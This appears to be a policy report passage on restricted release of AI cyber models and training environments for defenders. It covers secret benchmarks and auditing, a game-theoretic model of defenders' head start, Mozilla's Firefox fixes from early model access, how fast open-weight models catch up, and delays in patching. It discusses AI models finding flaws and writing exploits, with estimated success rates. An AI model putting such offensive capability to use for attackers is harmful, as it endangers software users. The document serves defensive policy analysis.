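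Tasks built from undisclosed flaws give the strongest protection against memorised answers, and Heldt and colleagues used some flaws that nobody had yet patched. Sometimes the model finds the flaw itself during a test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a memory flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, is reporting all such flaws to the parties responsible and has withheld the technical details.

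A tester who learns of a previously unknown flaw has a duty to report it, which starts the usual 90-day limit on secrecy and so limits how long the task can stay private. Withholding the report would preserve the test but leave everyone who runs the software exposed, which would be indefensible for a project meant to help defenders. A custodian should therefore report each flaw as soon as it is confirmed, use the task while the fix is being prepared, and retire it when the details are published. Once users have had time to install the fix, the retired task can join the public training set.

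### Whether outsiders can trust a secret test

Critics object that outsiders cannot check a secret test for errors or favouritism. The history of public tests supports this objection. Three experienced engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, and dozens of bad tasks still got through. Xiaomi found the faults in CyberGym's grader because the grader was public. Private sets presumably contain similar mistakes, and fewer people can notice them.

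Outsiders know about one such mistake only because AISI disclosed it. A wrong setting in Zero Energy's router let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected computers without first breaking into the outer ones. The mistake makes the result somewhat less impressive.

Maple and colleagues similarly disclosed that one of the eight tested models had helped generate one of the attacks, which may have made that model look less robust than it is. They also published the error rates of their automatic judge. On a sample labelled by people, it passed 16.4 percent of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9 percent of harmless answers as unsafe. These rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all answers, even if every one had been harmless. Under attack, it flagged only 18.65 percent.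 The labelled sample must have differed from the benchmark, perhaps by being harder to judge. An outsider can spot this mismatch from the published totals but would need the private records to explain it.

Admitting auditors answers this part of the objection well. An auditor can rerun the grader, read a sample of the tasks and look for correct solutions that the grader rejects, as OpenAI's engineers did. The auditor should have no product in the test. A review by a consortium member is better than none, but members may have an interest in the results.

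Favouritism is harder to rule out, because a custodian could show the tasks to one developer early or choose tasks that suit its model. One of the benchmark's authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models tested are Google's. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and the team chose models by a rule outsiders can check, based largely on downloads in the previous month. A custodian can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the private set before the first test. When it later releases the tasks, anyone can confirm that it didn't swap them after seeing the scores. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether a developer had seen the tasks early, so the custodian should also keep an access log for the auditor.

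Publishing old test sets lets everyone look for errors, though only after people have relied on the scores. It also gives attackers more training material. For repair tasks with long-fixed flaws, letting others check the test is worth that risk, because an outsider can replace the tasks for a few dollars. For a realistic network like Zero Energy, the custodian might publish the design and the agents' methods but let only auditors use the working range.

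## How long restricted release keeps defenders ahead

Restricted release helps defenders until attackers get the same material or something equally useful. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses a similar deadline for software flaws. A body such as CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, must decide how long to keep a flaw secret while the vendor works on a patch. If it publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before users can protect themselves. If it never publishes, the vendor has little reason to hurry, and attackers may find the flaw on their own. The best deadline is somewhere in between, and it works partly by making the vendor patch sooner.

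The benefit of secrecy also depends on what attackers can do without the disclosure. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) adds a hacker who has to search for flaws and users who may decide that an update isn't worth installing. In this analysis, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search with little effort, because the hacker would then probably attack anyway. AI agents are reducing that effort, which strengthens the case for early disclosure. The case for releasing a training environment is similarly stronger when outsiders can rebuild it for a few dollars per task.

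### A race in weekly rounds

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) asked the same question of timing about a laboratory with a new AI model. The laboratory chooses a window of W weeks in which only defenders can use the new model, while attackers keep the previous generation. If W is zero, both sides get the new model at the same time. The laboratory can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the old model.

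The two sides then compete for 48 rounds of seven days each over one, two or three flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once a patch is out, attackers can also work out an exploit from it. Each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on the step and on the model it has.

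If an attempt succeeds with probability κ, the average wait is 1/κ rounds. The average time for a whole sequence of steps is the sum:

E = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …

For Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the chance per round at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Releasing a tested patch always takes one round. If both sides have this model, the average times are:

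Attackers: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds

Defenders: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds

Attackers finish about three weeks sooner. If they have only Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, their chance of finding the flaw falls to 0.22, their chance of writing the exploit falls to 0.14, and they need about 11.7 rounds. Defenders with Mythos Preview then finish about a week and a half before them on average.

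Luck can easily reverse such a small lead. If each side works through its steps on one flaw, attackers finish first in about 69 percent of races when both have Mythos Preview. When attackers have only Opus 4.6, they finish first in about 45 percent of races, defenders finish first in 49 percent, and the rest are ties. So an advantage of one generation makes the race roughly even.

The same sum for the other models in the study shows when defenders fell behind.

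| Model that both sides have | Attackers' average time to an exploit | Defenders' average time to a released patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 rounds | 34.7 rounds |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues say attackers have the advantage because they have fewer steps to complete. This is only a partial explanation, because defenders finish first with the two oldest models despite having more steps. With those models, writing an exploit is so difficult that it takes longer than writing, testing and releasing a patch. Newer models have improved most at writing exploits, and defenders now finish after attackers because of their extra steps.

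A released patch doesn't end the danger, because users still have to install it. In the game, an exploit does one unit of damage per round if nobody has the patch. Once the patch is out, the damage in each round falls to:

1 − min(1, 0.11 × rounds since release)

Everyone therefore has the patch after about nine rounds. If attackers finish their exploit in the round when the patch comes out, they can still do about five units of damage before the last user installs it.

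Attackers who had no exploit can also develop one from the patch. This takes an average of 5.9 rounds with Opus 4.6, by which time about 65 percent of users are safe, and 3.4 rounds with Mythos Preview, by which time only about 38 percent are.

### What the window achieves

Landolt and colleagues solved the game backwards from the last round, finding each side's best move given what would follow. They measured defenders' welfare as the damage defenders suffered plus a small penalty for each action, so a number closer to zero is better. These results are for two flaws.

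| Who has Mythos Preview | Defenders' welfare | Attack frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides from the start | −13.22 | 0.34 |
| Only defenders for 24 rounds, then both | −9.74 | 0.27 |
| Only defenders for all 48 rounds | −9.47 | 0.26 |

Most of the benefit of keeping attackers out comes from the first 24 rounds, and another 24 rounds improve welfare by only 0.27. Defenders gain little when both sides get a better model. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises welfare from −13.79 to −13.22, but it also raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34.

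The laboratory also loses something by waiting, such as sales. If u(W) is defenders' welfare with a window of W rounds and c is the cost of each round's delay, the laboratory chooses W to maximise:

U(W) = u(W) − cW

With *c* at 0.05, the best window is 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate release, it gains 3.48 in welfare and loses 1.2 to delay. With only one flaw, the best window is 12 rounds, or 84 days. An embargo is worse than either because it loses the most to delay and gives defenders no advantage over attackers.

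No public data shows how much a laboratory loses from a week's delay, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values. The best window shortens as this loss grows. A laboratory may also choose a shorter window than is best for society, because it bears the loss while everyone who uses the software benefits.

Some head start was usually worthwhile even when the success rates varied. Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each step from one model to the next. A head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws, depending on the step. It was worthwhile least often for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with an average gain of 1.31, and most often for the step to Mythos Preview, with an average gain of 2.17.

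Defenders' welfare depended most on how quickly they could test and write patches. Repair environments train these skills, which is encouraging, but the improvement would have to be large. If training raised both of Mythos Preview's success rates by 0.10, defenders would need 8.8 rounds instead of 10.2, still more than the attackers' 7.1. To match the attackers, they would need success rates of about 0.70 for both steps, roughly double the current rates.

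### Assumptions behind the 168 days

The success rates are estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues got them by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and to judge the rates from benchmark results and other evidence. The five answers differed somewhat, and the random draws reflect those differences. But all five came from one AI model, so they may share its mistakes.

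Some measured results suggest that a new generation of models can bring a larger advantage than these estimates imply. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, developed working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, using the same harness. In the game, the chance of writing an exploit doesn't quite double between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but attackers without GPT-6 Cyber would have lacked a great deal of capability.

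The weekly rounds are also hard to match to real time. Each side can attempt only one step a week, so even a lucky defender needs four weeks to patch one flaw. Large software companies work on hundreds of flaws at once. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that attackers now turn a patch into an exploit within hours, but their rates imply an average of more than three weeks with Mythos Preview. In their tests, this rate affected the results least, partly because attackers could write an exploit from their own discovery about as quickly. That reason would no longer apply if working from a patch took hours and working without one still took weeks.

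The study makes defenders stronger than they are by letting them see exactly how far attackers have got, and makes attackers more harmful by having them ignore the cost of an attack. Landolt and colleagues argue that neither choice changes the main result, since defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers. Their argument is plausible for the direction of the result, but less so for the exact length of the window.

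A more serious problem is that the calculation keeps attackers at the Opus 4.6 level until the window ends, while real attackers gradually get better models from other sources. If their rates rose a quarter of the way towards those of Mythos Preview, they would need 10.0 rounds on average, slightly fewer than defenders. If they closed the whole gap at a steady pace over six and a half months, they would reach the quarter mark after about seven weeks. Defenders could therefore lose their advantage in new races long before attackers had an equally good model.

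The game also leaves out leaks. Under the earlier illustrative figures, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 45 percent with 30 recipients. An attacker who stole access in the first month would cut short the defenders' window, which was supposed to last five and a half months.

### The useful lead from an environment

Defenders can start using a finished model on the day they get access. An environment gives them nothing until someone trains a model in it, tests the result and puts it to work. The useful lead, L, is therefore:

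L = min(t_leak, t_rebuild, t_substitute) − t_delay

Defenders' lead ends when the material leaks, an outsider finishes an equivalent, or a public model or environment makes the material unnecessary, whichever happens first. The length of the lead is the time from the day defenders receive the environment to that event, minus the time they need to put their trained model into use. If the result is zero or negative, defenders never get ahead.

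Suppose a security vendor receives 1,000 restricted repair tasks based on public flaws. The vendor needs 30 days to connect the environment to its systems, 30 to train a model and 30 to test the model and add it to a product. An outsider starts building a replacement the same day, and one engineer spends half an hour on each of 1,600 candidate tasks.

| Event | Assumption | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
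| First leak | After three years | 1,095 |
| Outsider finishes rebuilding | 800 hours of checking, at 40 hours a week | 140 |
| Open-weight model is equally good at repair | After about six and a half months | 200 |
| Vendor's trained model is in use | Three stages of 30 days | 90 |

The useful lead is 140 − 90 = 50 days. If the outsider hires a second engineer, the rebuild takes 70 days and there is no lead. With only one engineer, the lead grows to 80 days if the outsider also has to train a model and that takes another 30 days.

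Better protection against leaks would make no difference in this example, because the rebuild happens years before the leak. If the vendor worked faster and cut its delay from 90 days to 60, its lead would grow from 50 days to 80. A custodian who spends three months vetting an applicant may therefore do more harm than good, unless the review prevents an early leak.

Material that outsiders can't rebuild gives defenders a longer lead. If the environment contained detailed records from a real hospital intrusion, the outsider might have to wait for an open-weight model with the same skill, and the vendor would have 110 days. For an undisclosed flaw, the lead lasts until someone else discovers the flaw or the patch reveals it. If the maintainers can fix the flaw without training a model, most of the 90-day delay disappears.

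The formula treats each event as happening on a known date. In practice, a custodian would have to estimate the chance of each event and update that estimate when, for example, a company published similar tasks. The formula also treats a rebuilt environment as equal to the original, even though its grader may be worse. An outsider with a poor copy might train a model that repairs simple flaws but fails on harder ones, so defenders would keep part of their lead.

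### What Mozilla did with early access

Mozilla is the clearest public example of a defender using a head start. According to its April 2026 announcement, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 then fixed 271 that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview, before Anthropic offered the model to the public.

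Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. An attacker would usually still need to combine it with other flaws to take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of protection. Mozilla generally doesn't write exploits to test whether a flaw would be enough on its own. The number of fixes therefore doesn't show how many attacks they prevented.

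Part of the jump from 22 to 271 also came from Mozilla's own engineering rather than the new model. After Anthropic sent its first reports in February, Mozilla built a harness on top of its fuzzing systems. The harness tested each suspected flaw by running code and discarded reports it couldn't reproduce. Even with Opus 4.6, it found many previously unknown flaws.

Mozilla could use its early access quickly because it had already built a system for removing duplicate reports, ranking flaws and getting fixes into releases, and found it easy to replace one AI model with another. Its delay in the formula was therefore very short. Mozilla also received a finished model. The recipient of an environment would have to train one first, so it would probably take longer, even with equally good engineers.

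The repairs still required code from more than 100 people, and others tested fixes or managed releases. Mozilla's staff also had to handle outside reports, which accounted for 41 of the 423 security flaws it fixed in April. A small volunteer project with the same access might have found dozens of flaws and fixed only a few before its head start ended.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a similar effort to repair the company's own systems, with more than 250 people working across over 100 service areas. Teams resolved 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. Other reports took longer to check because agents had to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy of the service. Some copies lacked software or were configured differently from the real service, which sometimes made it unclear whether the flaw didn't exist or the copy was broken. After OpenAI improved the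 copies, agents reproduced 19.5 percent of the findings.

Working containers can therefore help even defenders who never train a model. If a custodian shared them for widely used software, vendors could skip some of this setup and start validating flaws sooner. They would still have to copy their own services.

Firefox still had flaws after one round of early access. In November, according to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more that Mozilla classified as high severity, and showed that 30 known problems were worse than thought. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it got the reports. So defenders can lose ground again if they get early access to one model but not the next.

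Some improvements last longer because they block whole classes of attack. Before this project, security researchers reported ways to get around one of Firefox's layers of protection by altering certain internal objects, and Mozilla changed the browser to freeze those objects. In the harness logs, AI agents repeatedly tried that method and failed. A defender who uses part of a head start to make changes like this can block some attacks that a later model might otherwise discover.

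### How fast open-weight models catch up

Attackers can download open-weight models, so the time these models take to match the best closed ones roughly limits how long many of the leads defenders gain from restricted release can last. Recent estimates of that time range from about four to ten months.

| Comparison | Estimated lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
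| UK AI Security Institute, cyber skills, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | 4–6 months |
| The same study, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) provides the first estimate. The best open-weight model on its index in mid-October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 matched the level that the best closed models had reached in about mid-March to mid-April, shortly before or around when Mozilla released Firefox 150. If attackers started using GLM-5.3 immediately, Firefox users would have had about six months to install those 271 fixes. Most could have done so, since Firefox normally updates itself.

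Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate from the British institute. Epoch AI found a shorter lag for general ability, although *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that gap had widened slightly since October 2025. So the lead shows little sign of vanishing soon, but it is short enough that a slow training project could use up most of it.

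*How far behind are open models* found that open models lag several months further behind on tests whose data isn't public than on public ones. Contamination may have raised their scores on the public tests. If so, the public figures understate defenders' lead.

However, attackers don't always have to wait for open models to catch up. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that less advanced models already give criminals a meaningful advantage. A defender can have a much better model than an attacker and still be breached through a phishing message or an easily exploited flaw.

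However, criminals may be slow to use the AI available to them. Saxe (2026) points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for several years without completely changing how attackers work. Skilled groups can already break into most organisations by older methods, so they may feel less pressure than defenders to adopt new tools. Defenders' real lead could therefore last longer than the lag between models. But depending on this would be risky, because a single capable group could find flaws and share its exploits with others.

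The lag that matters for an environment is how far open models trail in the skill it trains. Open models have improved quickly at triggering known flaws, partly because OSS-Fuzz supplies so many examples. They may take longer to learn to judge whether a patch blocks every version of an attack. Restricting an environment for that task could therefore give defenders a longer lead than the general estimates suggest, if the task is also hard to rebuild.

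### The wait for patches

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that the world was in a "defender's window", a limited period for improving protection before strong attack capabilities became widely available. OpenAI's detailed proposal describes defenders' advantage as "potentially temporary". It asks governments to require AI developers, companies that host models and organisations that use them to secure their systems. It also calls for work on older problems, including insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

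OpenAI had accepted since April that restriction would only buy time. It said in its earlier cybersecurity plan that advanced cyber abilities would almost certainly spread worldwide, and that the challenge was to turn a temporary lead into lasting protection. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman made the case again in August in *The Defender's Window*. He acknowledged that open-weight models were only a few months behind, but argued that AI could eventually favour defenders by writing safer code and proving that it is secure.

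OpenAI sells the models and security services it recommends, so it benefits if organisations feel they have to act quickly. But the independent estimates of the open-weight lag support its central claim. It is harder to say how much protection defenders can put in place before the lead ends.

Brockman had an AI agent inspect his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them. He could approve every change immediately because he owned the site, but most repairs have to pass through several organisations. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), an announcement that Pipeline reprinted, acknowledges that reporting a flaw protects nobody until a fix is in use. OpenAI had this problem with its own repairs, when follow-up checks showed that some patches its engineers had accepted were missing from parts of its systems.

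Landolt and colleagues cite the security company Edgescan, which found that software companies took an average of about 63 days to repair a flaw. They used that figure as the time it takes for every user to get the patch. But if users install a patch at a steady rate over 63 days, the average wait is about half as long, so the rollout would have to take about 126 days for the average to be 63. An exploit ready when the patch came out could then do about 9.5 units of damage in the game instead of five.

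*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Estonian officials, business people and academics, reports that the time attackers take to exploit a flaw after it becomes public has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours. An organisation that takes 63 days to patch is therefore exposed for most of that period, even if a vetted defender found the flaw and supplied a good patch.

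Early access can make this problem worse for a while. Attackers can study each released patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a sudden increase in patches gives them more flaws to exploit on computers that haven't been updated. In the two-flaw version of the game, up to 54 percent of attacks worked this way when users were slow to install patches. The share fell to almost nothing when a patch could reach everyone in about two weeks. Mozilla usually keeps detailed flaw reports private for several months after a fix, which makes attackers work harder, but they can still examine the new code.

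Slow approval wastes defenders' lead even earlier. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) complains that US defenders must go through authorisation, procurement and audits, while attackers use whatever works. Ondrejka is a senior executive at Onebrief, a military software company, and discloses its commercial interest in these rules. He accepts that the controls respond to a real danger and that an intruder could steal a verified defender's access, so his complaint is best read as an argument for faster checks.

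Saxe goes further and wants closed models with strong cyber skills to be widely available, with monitoring to detect abuse. He argues that defenders have more people and computing power than attackers, and can inspect software before releasing it. He thinks the outcome depends on who adopts new abilities and how quickly. This is a good argument against long delays for hosted models, but it is weaker for a downloadable environment, because its builder can't see what people train in it or cut off someone who misuses it.

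Slow patching also isn't a reason to make an environment public from the start, because attackers would get the material sooner while users were still waiting for the same patches. But slow patching does mean that the same head start can be far more useful to one recipient than to another. A company that runs its own web service can protect all its customers the day it deploys a fix, so a 50-day lead might be plenty. A manufacturer whose hospital customers install updates twice a year could need six months to reach them all, about as long as open-weight models now take to catch up.
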